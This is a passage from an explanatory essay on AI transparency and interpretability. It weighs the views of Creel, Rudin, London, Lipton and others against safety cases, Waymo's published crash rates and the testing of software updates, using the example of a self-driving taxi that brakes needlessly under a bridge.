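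Creel was partly answering the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had argued that where scientists can't remove the opacity of a computer model, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve the model by trial and error. She replies that scientists, programmers and the public are right to want transparency, because they need it to explain results and find errors. Partial transparency of the relevant kind may be enough for either purpose. For the taxi, seeking this seems better than demanding to understand the whole network, although a replay shows only what changes the stop and won't necessarily yield a rule that predicts the next one.

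### Seeing without control

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They object to the reasoning that seeing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to control. Even complete knowledge of a system may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. An organisation can also hide important facts among a mass of disclosures, and individuals may have to find and interpret information they have no time to read.

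All of this could happen with the taxi. If the company published the network's weights and a million hours of video, a pedestrian under the bridge would be no safer. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions connected to a system as well as the machine itself. Even if the network's decisions can't be explained, the people who chose the training data, approved the update and set the limit for acceptable hard stops can answer questions.

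Their criticism applies less to expert investigators with legal powers. The NTSB could use Uber's log because its staff understood it, and NHTSA can press a company to recall its cars. But one of the ten limits affects experts too, because a disclosure describes a system at only one moment. A taxi may drive differently a month after investigators examine it.

### Using only models that people can read

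Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants companies to build readable models instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. Her main argument is that a separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, the company could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which ones.

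An explanation can also predict a model's output well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal record to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the American data she worked with, so an explanation based on race might reproduce many of the predictions even though the model never used race. Similarly, "the taxi brakes near bridges" might fit every recorded stop even if a sudden drop in brightness caused the braking.

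She disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well. A program found the rules by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

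Rudin also has a general reason to expect that good readable models exist. Limited data usually allow many models that are about equally accurate, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that people can read at least one. She hadn't yet met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. But the applications she lists are in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data often come as meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. A camera image has millions of pixels, and she agrees that a short list of rules about pixels would make no sense.

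For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those in stored pictures of that species. These similarities determine the result, so the explanation is part of the calculation. If the taxi worked this way, an engineer might see that it had matched the bridge's shadow to a pedestrian's dark coat, and could check after the update whether it still did.

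This would be much better than a plausible sentence written afterwards. However, naming a bird is far easier than planning a path through traffic, and the network learns for itself what counts as similar, so an engineer may see the match without understanding it. Lipton objects more broadly that requiring transparency could exclude every model able to match people at a complex task. He argues against giving up accuracy without a good reason, and on the road lower accuracy could mean more injuries.

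Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. She concedes that applying this too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. Her weaker proposal, which would suit cars better, is that a company that wants to use an opaque model must report how well readable methods perform on the same task. A self-driving taxi company would then have to build or test a design with readable steps, and regulators could see how much safety, if any, the opaque design adds.

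### Judging by tested performance

Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses examples from medicine to argue that reliable results can matter more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium helped patients with bipolar disorder although its mechanism was unclear. Theories about why a treatment works have often been wrong, so careful trials are the better guide. London would limit machine-learning systems to tasks on which tests have confirmed their accuracy.

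Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) reaches a similar position by asking why people want interpretability. Usually they want a decision that is justified or free of discrimination, and there may be other ways to get one. In the bridge example, she could reasonably say that people want the taxi to stop braking needlessly. If thousands of test drives confirm that it no longer does so, the lack of an explanation may not matter much.

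The best objection comes from models that did well on their tests for a bad reason. Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the data these patients died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. Rudin cites an X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of machine. Its accuracy could drop in a hospital with different equipment.

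London could rightly answer that these models needed testing under the conditions of their actual use. But such a test of the pneumonia model might have killed patients, whereas someone who could read the model could spot the asthma rule beforehand. The taxi, too, might pass every test under bridges in summer and brake again when the winter sun casts longer shadows. Understanding why it brakes helps testers decide what to test next. The taxi also differs from a drug because its software changes every few weeks, while an aspirin tablet contains the same substance as it did during the trial.

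### The standard for human drivers

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people apply a double standard by demanding more transparency from algorithms than from humans. People accept each other's decisions without knowing what happened in the brain, and are satisfied with reasons that refer to beliefs and aims. If a human taxi driver braked under the bridge and said, "I thought I saw someone", few passengers would demand more. Zerilli and colleagues think it unrealistic to require much more from an algorithm.

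Lipton's analysis partly supports them. He observes that humans have none of his three forms of transparency, and that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. But he also warns that people give respectable reasons for discriminatory decisions, and that engineers could end up training machines to do the same on a large scale.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) reply that a double standard is sometimes justified, and apply their argument to automated transport. Several reasons support their view in the taxi's case. One driver's odd habit affects one car, while a software fault may affect thousands on the same day. Passengers and other road users also know roughly what mistakes to expect from human drivers. Lipton makes a related point about trust. Handing over control does little harm if a machine makes mistakes only where humans would, but human supervision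 stays useful if the machine fails at things people find easy, such as ignoring an ordinary shadow.

Engineers can also require more of the taxi than of a human driver with little effort. They can run a stored recording through a copy of the network a hundred times, making the shadow a little lighter each time, which is impossible with a human driver. A court, however, can question a human driver, take away her licence or send her to prison, and it can't do the same with software. Treating the two alike would therefore give up the tests that copying and rerunning the software allow, while the court would still be unable to question it as a witness.

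### Safety cases

Regulators can't understand a network by reading it, and they can't wait years for crash data, so some ask the company for a safety case, which is a set of claims about safety, each supported by an argument and evidence. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American standards body UL first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should contain and gives long lists of hazards for the company to consider. It doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles. Under the standard, an independent assessor examines the case.

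For the taxi, one small part of a safety case might look like this (the figures are invented):

- The claim is that needless hard stops don't put following traffic at unreasonable risk.
- The argument is that such stops are rare, and that most drivers behind the taxi leave enough room to react.
- The evidence is a count of stops from test drives and simulations, together with reports of rear-end collisions.
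- The company will reopen the claim if the fleet makes more than one needless stop in 50,000 miles.

UL 4600 calls a measurement like the last one a safety performance indicator. Such an indicator makes the safety case useful for more than obtaining approval, because the stops under the bridge would count as evidence against a specific claim in it.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It covers how to choose training data, train and test a model, and monitor it after release, and it calls for an argument that the result is safe enough. Older vehicle standards focus on parts that break, or on functions that perform inadequately even when nothing is broken. A gap in a learned system's training data can be as dangerous as a broken sensor, so the company has to show, for example, that its videos include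 enough footage of low sun and dark underpasses.

Like a softgoal graph, a safety case records reasons and connects them to choices, but its evidence is open to challenge. It explains why the company thought the car was fit for the road, not why the car stopped. Its quality depends on the people who write it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A company with a launch date is similarly tempted to assume that its car is safe.

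### Published crash rates

The other common substitute for reading the software is to compare the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo has published the most. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with human crash rates. They estimated the human rates from police reports and mileage figures for the same areas and similar roads, and adjusted the injury figures for unreported crashes.

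| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% lower |

By September 2025, Waymo reported on its website that its cars had crashes with serious injuries about 90% less often than human drivers, based on 127 million miles. Liability claims reflect who was responsible better than a count of all crashes does. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied these claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among human-driven cars. The differences were nearly as large when they compared Waymo only with recent car models.

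These differences are too big to be explained by small errors in the human estimates. But Waymo's employees carried out or co-wrote all this work, and the adjustment for unreported injuries raises the human rate. Human averages also include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat them without matching a sober, attentive driver. The results also don't carry over to another company's learned system. Waymo uses several kinds of sensor and a separate check on the planned path, so its record provides little evidence about a car that drives from cameras through a single network.

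Deaths are too rare for even this much driving to settle. In the United States about 1.26 people die per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Using the rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the distance is

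−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses, whose red lights and stop signs mean that children may be crossing. The Austin school district had reported further violations even after Waymo changed the software. Comparing injuries would not have revealed the problem. The taxi that brakes under the bridge would also not appear in the crash figures unless someone ran into it.

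### What an update changes

Both substitutes assume that the car on the road is still the car the company tested. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month (an invented figure) would take more than two years to cover 275 million miles. If the company updates its software every month, no single version would ever drive that far. The company can pool results from several versions, but only if the updates change little that affects safety.

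Rudin argues that when the data allow many good models, a small change to the data or the training method can produce a completely different model with much the same accuracy. She regards this mainly as an opportunity, since experts can choose the model they find easiest to read. But it also suggests that an updated taxi can behave very differently in particular situations even if its overall score barely changes.

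Suppose the company counts needless hard stops over a million miles before the update and another million after it:

| Where the taxi stopped | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Under the bridge | 30 | 0 |
| Beside parked buses | 5 | 15 |
| Elsewhere | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

Needless stops have fallen by half, from 40 to 20. This is unlikely to be chance, because the usual estimate of the difference's random variation is √(40 + 20) ≈ 7.7. A company that published only the total could truthfully report a clear improvement. But stops beside buses have tripled, and children are more likely to step out there than under a railway bridge.

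Engineers can look for such changes before release by running both versions on the same stored recordings and examining every place where the paths differ. Creel describes a similar comparison in cosmology. Scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages, and the disagreements revealed coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. The method doesn't require anyone to understand either network. But a recording stays the same whatever the new version does. If the new version brakes where the old one carried on, the rest of the video no longer shows what its cameras would have seen, and the engineers have to continue in a simulator.

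UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, already requires manufacturers to track the software versions in their vehicles and to assess whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. Under UL 4600, a company also has to reconsider the parts of its safety case that a change affects. When written code changes, engineers can often narrow down those parts by looking at which lines are different. But retraining a network may change almost every weight, so they have to rely on tests to find out which claims in the safety case are in doubt.

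A company could still publish a useful account of each update, even though nobody wrote a braking rule for it to disclose. If its taxis had been stopping needlessly at bridges, it might report that engineers added 40,000 videos of bridges and that these stops fell from 30 to none per million miles. It might also report that stops beside buses rose from 5 to 15 per million miles, for reasons the engineers had not yet found. This account would give a regulator grounds to keep the taxis away from school buses until the engineers knew more, whereas the file of model weights would not.
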